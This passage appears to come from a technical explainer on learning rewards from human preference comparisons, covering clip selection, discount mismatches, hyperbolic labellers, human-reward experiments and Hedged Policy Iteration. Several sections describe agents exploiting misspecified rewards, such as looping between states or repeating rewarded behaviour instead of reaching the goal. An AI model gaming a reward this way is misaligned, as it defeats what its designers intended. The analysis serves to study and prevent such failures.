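Pairs of clips with similar true reward are useful if the labeller follows the logistic model, but not if the labeller can't see small differences and guesses. Mu and colleagues labelled pairs of 1.5-second clips themselves, with 60 pairs for each size of difference in true reward. Their labels matched the true reward less often as the difference shrank, and labellers with less experience than the researchers might do worse.

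Their remedy is to compare different kinds of behaviour. Before any labelling, the agent learns a range of distinct skills, such as different ways of moving. The software then scores each candidate pair by

(1 + difference between the skills' estimated returns) × (1 + disagreement between reward models),

with both quantities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and picks the pairs with the highest scores. To test this, Mu and colleagues used a simulated labeller that guessed whenever the returns of the two full trajectories were too close.

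| Simulated task | Distinguishable pairs, chosen by disagreement | Distinguishable pairs, chosen by skill and disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged cheetah, running | 33% | 48% |
| Two-legged walker, running | 24% | 46% |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 36% | 38% |
| Four-legged robot, running | 25% | 29% |

The gain was small for the four-legged robot. The test also favours the method, because the simulated labeller judges by the return of the full trajectory, the same quantity the software estimates for each skill. A continuing task has no full trajectory, so a designer would have to use each skill's average reward or its return over a fixed period.

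An easier remedy is to let people answer "equally good". In Lee and colleagues' experiments, uncertainty sampling produced more ties than other methods but still led to better behaviour. A tie shows that two segments have similar scores, whereas a single forced guess can teach the model a difference that doesn't exist.

### Choosing a policy when the reward remains uncertain

Even well-chosen pairs may leave several reward functions that fit the answers but lead to different behaviour. Most algorithms use whichever one training happens to find. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across all of these functions.

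In one example, a driver values three kinds of object along a road, and the learner wants to know how much better one policy is than another by the driver's standards. The true difference is 0.39, but the learner has only six pieces of feedback, and the reward functions that fit them give differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward function in the set could be wrong by up to 1.64. Because the range includes both negative and positive values, the six pieces of feedback are not enough to show which policy is better.

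The same rule can guide the choice of a policy. Suppose the designer of the workshop robot has not linked the two rooms, but knows that carrying earns 2 per step and that polishing earns between 0 and 5. Staying to polish loses at most 2 per step, if polishing earns 0, while leaving to carry loses at most 3, if polishing earns 5, so staying is more robust. Leaving with a probability of 0.4 and otherwise staying forever is better than either, with an expected loss of at most 1.2 per step.

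The calculation depends on the limits of 0 and 5, because without them the worst loss could be arbitrarily large. Lazzati and Metelli assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Their algorithm also works only for tasks of fixed length, and it estimates how much better one given policy is than another without searching for the best policy.

Their rule takes the existing feedback as fixed, but the workshop robot can wait for more. Waiting in the workshop for any finite time doesn't lower its long-run average reward, while going through the door is irreversible. The robot should therefore stay until people have compared polishing with carrying, provided that the designer can get a clip of carrying from another robot or a simulator.

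## When the labeller and the agent weigh time differently

Designers often assume that the labeller judges a segment by the plain sum of its rewards (a within-segment discount of d = 1), but give the agent a planning discount γ of about 0.99.

Knox and colleagues suspect that designers should use the labeller's discount factor (γ) both to fit the reward and to plan with it. They call this advice speculative, because research on learning from preferences lacks a rigorous treatment of discounting. The advice is also hard to apply, because deep reinforcement learning often needs a lower γ than the task calls for, though they expect this weakness to be temporary.

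A gap between the labeller's discount factor d and the agent's discount factor γ is harmless if the labeller judges fixed-length clips by partial return and the designer fits the answers with the right d. It matters when the answers leave potential shaping undetermined, as comparisons of whole trajectories do. Assuming the wrong d causes a separate problem.

### Comparing by discounted return, planning for the average

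Suppose an agent can stay in state A for a reward of 1 per step, stay in state B for 0, or move between them for 0. The labeller compares endless trajectories by discounted return with d = 0.9. Shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −20 adds 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 1 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0 − 18 + 20 = 2 |
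| Move from A to B | 0 | 0 − 18 − 0 = −18 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | 0 − 0 + 20 = 20 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the same behaviour is optimal under both reward functions. Starting from A, staying is worth 10 and moving to B for good is worth 0 under either function. Starting from B, staying is worth 0 under the true rewards and moving to A for good is worth 9. Shaping raises these values to 20 and 29, so moving to A is still better. But an agent that maximises average shaped reward settles in B, because it gets 2 per step there and only 1 per step in A.

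A less extreme mismatch can have the same effect. For an agent that plans with γ, we can split the shaping term in two:

dΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (γ − d)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is ordinary shaping for this agent, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The rest acts as a real reward of −(γ − d)Φ(s′) for every step that ends in s′. In the example, the agent gets a false bonus of 20(γ − 0.9) for each step that ends in B. This bonus exceeds the reward for staying in A once γ is above 0.95, so an agent with the common setting of 0.99 also ends up in B. With a larger potential, even a smaller mismatch would be harmful.

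A penalty on large rewards would favour the true function here because its rewards are smaller, but it would favour the wrong function if the shaped rewards were the true ones.

Real clips are finite, which helps if they start in different states. Asking the labeller to compare a long stay in A with a long stay in B distinguishes the true rewards from the shaped ones, since the true rewards favour the stay in A by about 10 and the shaped rewards favour the stay in B by about 10. Long clips that share a starting state are much less useful, because after 50 steps a potential of −20 at the end of a clip changes its score by only about 0.1.

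### Comparing by average, planning with a discount

The opposite mismatch can also mislead the agent. Suppose an agent in state P can earn 0.01 per step by staying there, or earn nothing by going to state Q and straight back. A labeller who compares long-run averages prefers staying. Rewards of +1 for going to Q and −1 for coming back fit the labeller's answers equally well, because they still average 0.

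With these rewards and γ = 0.9, going back and forth for ever is worth

1 − 0.9 + 0.9² − 0.9³ + … = 1/1.9 ≈ 0.53,

while staying is worth 0.01/0.1 = 0.10. The agent therefore goes back and forth, collecting each +1 just before the −1 that cancels it.

The split above explains this too. Comparing by average corresponds to d = 1, so the agent gets a false reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) each time it arrives in a state s′. Here Φ(Q) is 1, so the false reward for arriving in Q is 0.1.

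Raising γ shrinks the false reward. In this example, staying becomes the better choice once γ is above about 0.980. But rewards of +100 and −100 would fit the answers just as well, and the agent would then need a γ above 0.9998. No fixed γ below 1 is safe unless the designer can limit the size of the potential. An agent that plans for average reward avoids the problem, because it uses the same objective as the labeller.

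### Assuming the wrong discount inside a clip

The other danger is fitting the answers with the wrong discount d. Suppose the labeller's d is 0.7 and the designer assumes 1. Each clip runs from dock to dock and shows the courier robot either waiting five times or making one round.

The round earns twice as much total reward as the waits, but the labeller gives the waits a score of 1 + 0.7 + … + 0.7⁴ = 2.77 and the round a score of 10 × 0.7⁴ = 2.40. The designer mistakes this gap for a difference in total reward, concludes that waiting earns more per step, and builds an agent that never leaves the dock.

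Cutting at random times gives some protection. If a clip starts at a random moment in the long run of a policy, the expected reward at each of its steps is g, so its expected discounted score is

g + dg + … + dⁿ⁻¹g = g(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d).

The factor after g is the same for every policy, so the policy with the higher average reward also has the higher mean score, whatever the labeller's discount. But in dock-to-dock clips, the payment always comes on the last step, which the labeller weights least.

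The fitted rewards for single steps can still be wrong. With all possible two-step clips of the courier and the labeller's discount still at 0.7, no reward function fits every answer exactly if the designer assumes d = 1. In a least-squares fit to the log-odds that weights every clip equally, the round is worth 0.85 more per step than waiting, close to the true difference of 1. But the fit also makes the third step of the round worth 3.45 more than the fourth, although both are actually worth 0. The courier has no decision to make at those steps, but a robot that did could choose badly because of this error.

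Some simulated labellers have the opposite bias. The benchmark by Lee and colleagues includes a "myopic" labeller, which gives the last step of a clip full weight and multiplies the weight by a fixed factor for each step further back. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses the same labeller with a factor of 0.9, so in a 50-step clip the first step counts for about 0.6% as much as the last. This labeller is more like a person who forgets how a clip began than one who is impatient. In the notation used here, d is 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

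### When comparisons reveal the discount

Knox and colleagues prove that comparing single-step clips can't reveal the discount if the labeller judges by partial return. A single-step clip's score is its immediate reward, so the same answers are consistent with any discount. The best policy, however, usually depends on the discount the agent plans with. They note that fine-tuning language models, the best-known application of the method, uses single-step clips.

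If the labeller judges by regret, the discount affects even comparisons of single steps, because regret includes the value of the next state. For a labeller with a discount of 0.5, waiting at the dock has a regret of 0 and setting out has a regret of 1.31. With a discount of 0.9, the regrets are 0.60 for waiting and 0 for setting out. Knox and colleagues show that fitting the reward and discount together to such answers recovers the labeller's best policies. But planning with the fitted reward and a different discount brings back the false rewards described above, because regret leaves potential shaping undetermined.

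Clips of two or more steps can reveal d under partial return. Designers can run the following calculation as a check, which requires two actions that lead from one state to the same next state with different rewards.

Suppose the courier can spend a step at the dock either idling or sorting parcels, and sorting earns δ more. Take two clips in which the robot idles throughout, and replace one idle step in the first clip with sorting. If the replaced step comes i steps after the start, everything else cancels and the log-odds of preferring the first clip are

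L(i) = dⁱδ.

Now repeat the comparison with the sorting step later, at position j. Dividing one result by the other removes δ:

L(j)/L(i) = dʲ⁻ⁱ, so d = [L(j)/L(i)]^(1/(j − i)).

The designer doesn't need to know any rewards or how sensitive the labeller is to them, because these scale both log-odds equally. The table shows the log-odds for δ = 2 and 11-step clips. The hyperbolic labeller weights a reward t steps into the clip by 1/(1 + 0.2t), and the last labeller favours recent steps by a factor of 0.9.

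| Position of the sorting step | Exponential, d = 0.9 | Hyperbolic | Favours recent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.70 |
| 6th | 1.18 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 11th | 0.70 | 0.67 | 2.00 |

For the exponential labeller, 1.18/2.00 is 0.59, so d is the fifth root of 0.59, or about 0.9. About 400 answers at each of the first two positions would give d a standard error of about 0.02. The designer can use the third position to test whether the discount is exponential. If it is, moving the sorting step five places later always multiplies the log-odds by the same number. For the hyperbolic labeller, the two ratios are 0.50 and 0.67, and the designer would need roughly 1,600 answers at each position to detect the difference between them at two standard errors.

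The check also works without a sorting action, using any two stretches of equal length that start in the same state and end in the same state. For the courier, the designer can compare a round followed by five waits with ten waits, and then five waits followed by a round with the same ten waits. With d = 0.9, the log-odds are 2.47 and 1.46, which again have a ratio of 0.59. It is quicker to compare the two mixed clips with each other. They contain the same steps in a different order, so a labeller who doesn't discount is indifferent, while one with d = 0.9 prefers the clip with the earlier round 73% of the time.

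The clips in each pair begin and end in the same states, so the result is the same whether the labeller judges by partial return or by regret, at least when transitions are deterministic. But the method assumes that the labeller's mistakes follow the logistic model, and the check fails completely if the labeller never makes mistakes. If 10% of answers are random, the sorting test gives an estimate of 0.91 instead of 0.90. This bias grows with δ, so small differences in reward are safer.

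A designer who has measured d must still decide whether the agent should plan with it. If a robot takes ten steps a second, a discount of 0.9 per step makes a reward five seconds away almost worthless. A labeller who weights a clip this way probably does so out of a habit of attention, and is unlikely to mean that the robot should ignore everything later.

### Labellers who don't discount exponentially

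Knox and colleagues doubt that any fixed d describes people well, because psychologists and economists have firmly established that people don't usually discount exponentially. People with special training, such as in finance, may be an exception. A popular alternative is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). This weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

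A hyperbolic labeller can reverse its preference when clips get longer. With k = 1, five waits score 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.28 and one round scores 10/5 = 2, so the labeller prefers waiting. In ten-step clips, the waits score 2.93 and two rounds score 10/5 + 10/10 = 3, so the labeller prefers the rounds. An exponential labeller would not reverse its preference, because each option's score for the second five steps is its score for the first five multiplied by the same constant.

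Preferences can also change as time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person who can buy a gym membership for −1, then exercise for −16 and receive a benefit of 30 one step later. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such a reversal.

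"The best policy" is therefore ambiguous for this person. Skalse and Abate define three candidates:

- A resolute agent keeps to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises.
- A naive agent plans afresh at every step without expecting to change its mind, so it buys the membership and goes home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees the change and never buys the membership.

They study what an observer can learn about the reward from demonstrations by agents of each kind, assuming that the agents choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. Suppose the demonstrator and the agent that will use the learned reward differ in how much weight they give the second step relative to the first. Then, in nearly every episodic environment, for every true reward function there is another that fits the demonstrations perfectly but gives the new agent a different policy. If the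 two discounts agree on the second step but differ later, the same failure still occurs in at least one environment. Matching a hyperbolic demonstrator with k = 1 to an agent with γ = 0.5 would therefore not be enough in general, even though both halve the weight of the second step.

These theorems cover only episodic tasks, because the hyperbolic weights sum to infinity over an endless future. In a continuing task, we can instead compare totals after T steps. The hyperbolic total of a repeating policy is approximately (g/k) ln T plus a constant, so the policy with the higher average reward g eventually has the higher total. A hyperbolic judge who saw a long enough stretch would therefore agree with the average-reward criterion, but might favour waiting when shown a five-step clip.

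The warning about demonstrations doesn't apply to every kind of comparison. For the courier, fixed-length clips determine the reward up to a constant for any known set of positive weights, exponential or not. The argument for the plain sum, which replaces one wait at a time with a step of the round, also works for these weights. The designer can then plan with any discount, since the reward no longer includes the labeller's weights. The hard part is finding the weights. Knox and colleagues suggest approximating hyperbolic discounting with a mixture of exponential discount functions when interpreting people's preferences.

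### Inferring the reward and the discount together

With demonstrations, the designer usually has to guess the agent's discount. An observer who sees the courier always waiting, and wrongly believes it plans with γ = 0.9, will conclude that the payment is below 6.24. The payment is actually 10, and the courier waits because its real discount is 0.7.

Several demonstrators can help. Cao and colleagues' result for two agents with different discounts requires the observer to know both discounts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) drops this condition. It studies experts who share a goal but differ in how far ahead they look, such as intensive-care teams that differ in how aggressively they take patients off ventilators.

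The paper shows that if the discounts are wrong for experts who choose better actions more often, either no reward function reproduces the experts' behaviour, or exactly one does, up to a constant, and it may be false. The first outcome reveals that the discounts are wrong. In the paper's experiments with more than two experts, only a small range of discounts allowed any reward function to fit, so the data often identified both the discounts and the reward. Searching for the best-fitting discounts was unreliable for experts who always choose optimally, because the standard method could assign the same discount to experts who behaved differently.

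Segment comparisons from a single labeller can expose a wrong discount, as the courier's two-step clips do, but a designer might mistake the poor fit for random error, particularly if a neural network absorbs part of it. Improving the model of the labeller is still worthwhile, even if it never becomes exact. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites experiments on demonstrations in which wrong models of the demonstrator led to large errors in the reward, and better models reduced them.

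### Experiments with reward given by people

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tested how planning discounts interact with human feedback. People watched an agent and pressed one key to reward it or another to punish it. The agent learned to predict this feedback and used its predictions as the reward function. The feedback consisted of ratings rather than comparisons, but the experiments test what happens when people give feedback under one discount and an agent plans with another.

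Earlier systems of this kind mostly used discount factors between 0 and 0.9, lower than is usual with a programmed reward. An apparent exception used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away had only 13% of its full weight.

In the first experiment, Knox and Stone took feedback from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley. During that training, the agent had considered only its immediate reward, equivalent to γ = 0. They then held the 19 learned reward functions fixed and planned with 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. With γ = 1, all 19 produced the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. The agents collected more of the predicted human reward as their driving got worse.

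This happened because people reward more than they punish. Of 46 people in two earlier experiments, 45 gave more positive feedback than negative. An agent that valued the distant future could therefore get more reward by repeating a loop of rewarded behaviour than by reaching the goal, which ended the episode.

Knox and Stone then made the task continuing by sending the car back to its starting point whenever it reached the top. Performance improved at every discount factor of 0.3 or above, and at γ = 0.99 the car reached the top an average of 153 steps sooner than before. But performance was best at 0.7 and especially poor above 0.9. One reason may be the mismatch with the original feedback. Another may be that the learning algorithm mostly updated its estimates for states near the car, which caused trouble in other experiments too.

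In a further experiment meant to remove the mismatch, new volunteers trained a robot that already planned with the discount factor (γ) under test. The robot had to cross a 30-cell maze, and it recalculated its plan across the whole maze many times per step. In the episodic version, success fell as γ rose, and 35 of the 42 learned reward functions contained a loop with positive total reward. In the continuing version, with 107 people, success was similar for all discount factors below 1, and γ = 0.99 had the highest share of robots that reached the goal all five times.

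The high discount factor also helped robots cope with situations that their trainers had not covered. Knox and Stone started each successfully trained robot from each of ten cells that were off the usual route. With γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 robots reached the goal from every cell. When an obstacle blocked the route, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. The robots with low discount factors had learned which moves people approved of, while many of those with γ = 0.99 had also learned where the goal was.

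These gains depended on good planning. When the robot updated mainly the states near its current position, it took an average of 272 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 93 when it updated the whole maze. Positive feedback made familiar states look better than unexplored ones, so the robot stayed near places it had already visited. Knox and Stone therefore recommended low discount factors for practical use at the time, and continuing tasks with high discount factors for research.

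Comparing clips of equal length avoids part of this problem, because if the labeller overrates every step by the same amount, the excess cancels out. It doesn't cancel if the labeller overrates some states more than others, and an agent that plans far ahead can still repeat a loop of states to collect the difference.

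## Comparing single moments of long-run behaviour without a reward function

Fitting a reward function assumes that one number per step can express what the labeller wants. The alternative is to use the comparisons directly and look for a policy that no other policy beats in them. Colaço Carr and colleagues do this for endless tasks in a model they call the Markov decision contest. The labeller compares single moments, each a state and the action the agent takes there, so the designer never has to decide where a segment begins or ends.

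### The average margin

A preference margin M(x, y) measures how strongly the labeller prefers moment x to moment y. It is positive if the labeller prefers x and 0 if they are indifferent, and swapping the moments reverses its sign.

To compare two policies, imagine running each for ever, picking one moment at random from each run and noting the margin. The average over many such draws is

Σ p(x) q(y) M(x, y),

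where p(x) is the long-run fraction of steps that the first policy spends on moment x, q(y) is the same for the second policy and moment y, and the sum covers every pair of moments. A policy is optimal if its average margin over every other policy is at least 0.

Suppose the margin is a difference in reward, M(x, y) = r(x) − r(y). Each policy's fractions add up to 1, so the sum splits into Σ p(x)r(x) − Σ q(y)r(y), which is the first policy's average reward minus the second's. The optimal policies are then exactly those with the highest average reward. The courier spends a fifth of the time on each of the round's five steps, so the round's average margin over waiting is 4/5 × (0 − 1) + 1/5 × (10 − 1) = 1. This equals the difference between their average rewards, which are 2 and 1 per step.

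The result depends on the size of the margins, as the table shows for five ways of turning the labeller's judgements into numbers.

| Margin | Wait over an unpaid step | Payment over a wait | Average for the round over waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in reward | 1 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Winner only (+1 or −1) | 1 | 1 | −0.60 |
| Logistic choice probability minus ½ | 0.23 | 0.50 | −0.08 |
| Log-odds of the choice | 1 | 9 | 1.00 |
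| Log-odds when 10% of answers are random | 0.89 | 2.94 | −0.12 |

If the designer records only winners, waiting comes out ahead, for the same reason that error-free comparisons of single steps failed to identify the courier's best policy. Colaço Carr and colleagues warn that using logistic choice probabilities directly as margins can also give the wrong policy, and they recommend fitting M to the log-odds instead. The last row shows that even fitting to the log-odds fails if some answers are random and the designer doesn't account for that randomness.

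### Preferences that go round in a circle

Margins can also represent preferences that no reward function can. For example, a labeller might rate three ways of walking on position, speed and stability and, between any two, prefer the one that is better on two of the three criteria.

| Gait | Position | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on position and speed, B beats C on position and stability, and C beats A on speed and stability. A reward function would have to rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible.

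The contest still has a solution. If every win has the same margin, the robot should spend a third of its time on each gait. Against a robot that always uses A, it wins when using C, loses when using B and ties when using A, so its average margin is 0. The same holds against B, C and any mixture of the three. If C's win over A were four times as strong as the other two wins, the best shares would be 1/6 for A, 2/3 for B and 1/6 for C. The robot would use B most because B beats C, the gait with the largest winning margin.

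Circles also arise when a designer pools the answers of several people who are each consistent, a problem known as Condorcet's paradox. If one person ranks the gaits A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A.

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) argue that a reward model fitted to such answers has to break the tie, usually based on noise in the data. They tested this by pooling three simulated populations with different preferences over three options. The reward-model method always settled on a single option, while their method, self-play preference optimization, found almost exactly the right mixture.

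### What the theory guarantees

The 2023 paper *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* had already proved, for a broad class of problems, that optimal policies can exist when no reward function expresses the preferences. The contest is a narrower model that also gives practical ways to find such policies.

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that if the environment is unichain, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal among all policies whose long-run frequencies exist, including those that remember everything the agent has done. This holds because the average margin depends only on these frequencies, and a policy without memory can reproduce any frequencies that a policy with memory can achieve. The policy without memory may need to choose at random, as with the three gaits. For average reward, a policy that always takes the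 same action in each state is enough.

They also show that a computer can find an optimal policy exactly in time polynomial in the number of states times the number of actions. Their method works with the long-run frequencies, using the fact that the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it. With 20 states and 4 actions, this gives a linear program with 101 variables and 181 constraints. The obvious method, which treats every deterministic policy as a separate move in a game, would have about 1.1 trillion moves.

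### Hedged Policy Iteration

Large tasks have too many states for the linear program, so the paper also gives an approximate algorithm, Hedged Policy Iteration.

1. Start with a policy that picks every action with equal probability.
2. Calculate the current policy's long-run frequencies and add them to a running average.
3. Score each moment by its average margin over a moment drawn from the current policy's own behaviour.
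4. For each action in each state, add up the expected scores from that moment onwards. This total is the action's value.
5. Multiply each action's probability by exp(η × value), where η sets the size of the update, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, then return the policy whose long-run frequencies equal the running average.

Suppose the margins are differences in reward and the courier currently chooses between waiting and the round with equal probability. It earns 11 in every six steps on average, or 1.83 per step. A wait scores 1 − 1.83 = −0.83, and the five steps of a round score 10 − 5 × 1.83 = 0.83 in total. The round's value is therefore 1.67 higher than the wait's. With η = 0.5, the update raises the probability of choosing the round from 50% to about 70%.

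The final averaging matters when preferences are cyclic. If the robot mostly uses gait A, the value of C rises. Once C is common, the value of B rises, and then that of A again. The average of all the policies converges even though the latest policy keeps cycling through the three gaits.

The algorithm has to average frequencies rather than action probabilities. Suppose one policy always waits at the dock and another always makes the round. Averaging their frequencies means the courier should spend half its time waiting. Because a round takes five times as long as a wait, the courier must choose to wait in 5/6 of its decisions. Averaging the action probabilities would give 1/2, and the courier would spend only a sixth of its time waiting.

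After K iterations, no other policy has an average margin over the returned one of more than

4 M_max τ √(ln(number of actions)/K),

where M_max is the largest possible margin and τ measures how slowly policies settle into their long-run frequencies. Halving this limit takes four times as many iterations. With two actions, M_max = 1 and τ = 10, guaranteeing a margin of at most 0.1 takes about 111,000 iterations. The experiments used about 490, so the guarantee says little about how well the algorithm does in practice.

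The guarantee also requires an aperiodic environment, in which no deterministic policy falls into a fixed rhythm. The courier's world fails this condition because a robot that always makes the round returns to the dock every five steps, so the total in step 4 never settles. Colaço Carr and colleagues suggest adding a small chance of returning to the starting distribution from every state, which introduces occasional resets to a task that has none. A small chance of a one-step delay at each place would also break the courier's rhythm.

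### Experiments on simulated robots

For large tasks, neural networks replace the exact calculations, and a sample of recorded moments replaces the frequencies. Colaço Carr and colleagues tested this version and a variant, HPI-Clip, which limits the size of each update in the same way as the standard algorithm PPO. They compared both with self-play preference optimization, which judges whole trajectories and gives every step equal credit.

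The experiments used 13 simulated robot tasks, each with a default length of 2,048 steps. Each method trained on every task ten times for a million steps. In 11 tasks, the margins were differences in a known reward, so an ordinary reward function would have expressed the goal perfectly. The other two tasks had cyclic preferences. In one, moments when a walking robot was high beat moments when it was fast, fast moments beat stable ones, and stable moments beat high ones. In the other, a robot arm had to keep sweeping its fingertip round in a large circle.

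The researchers measured performance over all of training and calculated 95% confidence intervals. They report that in 12 of the 13 tasks, the interval for Hedged Policy Iteration "either exceeds or overlaps with" that of the self-play method. Because this count includes overlaps, it means only that the self-play method was clearly better in one task. The separate counts are more informative.

| Tasks and method | Clearly better than self-play | Overlap | Clearly worse |
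|---|---|---|---|
| 11 reward-based tasks, Hedged Policy Iteration | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 11 reward-based tasks, HPI-Clip | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 cyclic tasks, each method | 2 | 0 | 0 |

These results favour the new method, but they don't test it in a continuing task. Every run had a time limit, some tasks ended early, and the agents used a discount factor of γ = 0.99 rather than optimising the long-run average. The self-play method was also reimplemented with PPO, whereas Swamy and colleagues used a different learning algorithm for their robot tasks.

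At first, all the methods collapsed in easy tasks such as balancing a pole, because new policies could rarely beat earlier ones that were already nearly perfect. Adding comparisons between each step and 100 moments from the first, untrained policy solved the problem. When margins are differences in reward, the added comparisons only add a constant to every step's score, which can matter in the tasks that end early.

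Another experiment varied the number of steps over which the software averaged the scores. Averaging over one step gives HPI-Clip, and averaging over the whole trajectory gives the self-play method. Performance fell in most tasks as the number of steps rose, which suggests that spreading credit evenly caused much of the self-play method's disadvantage. The experiment doesn't show that labellers should judge shorter clips, because the scores always came from comparisons of single moments.

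### Where the comparisons come from

In the reward-based tasks, the software compared each step with at least 100 stored moments, for a total of at least 100 million comparisons per run. People can't answer that many questions, so in practice the designer has to train a model to predict their answers. The model takes two moments and estimates the margin between them, so the designer no longer has to assume that each moment has its own score.

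Colaço Carr and colleagues tried this with 100,000 simulated comparisons per task and three preference models. In the 11 reward-based tasks, Hedged Policy Iteration was clearly better than self-play in eight and clearly worse in one, while HPI-Clip was better in seven and worse in one. Both were again better in the two cyclic tasks. The test was fairly easy, though, because the comparisons came from agents already trained on the true margins, so the data included good behaviour.

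Swamy and colleagues used simulated answers directly, without fitting a reward model, and reversed some of the answers at random. Their method matched reward modelling in some tasks but did noticeably worse in others, probably because a fitted model averages out mistakes in the answers.

In a summary for general readers, Colaço Carr and colleagues suggest that their results make it more feasible to train conversational assistants directly on preferences. Their experiments did not include conversations or human labellers.

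### What single moments leave out

When labellers compare single moments, the designer doesn't have to choose a segment length or a discount within each segment, and there is no risk that the segment length matches a cycle in the task. The algorithm works out the later consequences of an action, so the labeller doesn't have to see them.

But people may find isolated moments hard to judge. Christiano and colleagues tried single frames instead of clips in their robot tasks and found they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. People took a while to understand what was happening in a short clip, so shortening it further saved little time. Longer clips were more helpful per clip, though less helpful per frame. *LEMUR* worked with single steps, but its teachers were simulated, so they didn't need time to understand a scene.

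Many pairs of moments are also ties. Two moments drawn at random from the courier's round have equal rewards 68% of the time. In a 50-step round with one payment, this rises to 96%. Christiano and colleagues compared clips rather than single states, and noted that this kept ties from ever making up a large majority of their data.

Labellers may also judge a moment partly by where it leads. This is harmless if they judge by regret. But if they add only the value of the next state, a courier that can idle at place 4 may again stay there forever, and single moments don't give the designer enough information to correct for this. Assmus finds a related problem when segments shrink to one step. Any error in the labeller's estimate of the future then counts in full, and more labels don't reduce it.

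Finally, the average margin ignores the order of events. Suppose a robot repeatedly crosses a road, and its state doesn't record whether it has looked for traffic. One policy alternates between looking and crossing. Another looks twice, then crosses twice, so it makes half its crossings without looking just beforehand. A third tosses a coin at every step to choose between the two actions, and on average it also makes half its crossings without looking just beforehand. All three spend half their time on each action in the long run, so they receive equal ratings in the contest.

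The designer can fix this by adding "has looked since the last crossing" to the state. A blind crossing and a safe one then count as different moments, so the labeller can rate the blind one lower. The contest shares this weakness with reward functions for single steps, which need the same fix. But each added yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so ten can multiply it by 1,024.

Comparing whole trajectories avoids having to record such facts in advance. Swamy and colleagues trained agents to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the total in the last quarter of each episode below a limit. Agents trained with their method learned to earn most of their reward early, while those trained with a reward model for single steps often struggled. A continuing task has no last quarter, but a similar rule, such as a limit on the reward earned in each hour, would require adding the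 time and the reward earned so far to the state.
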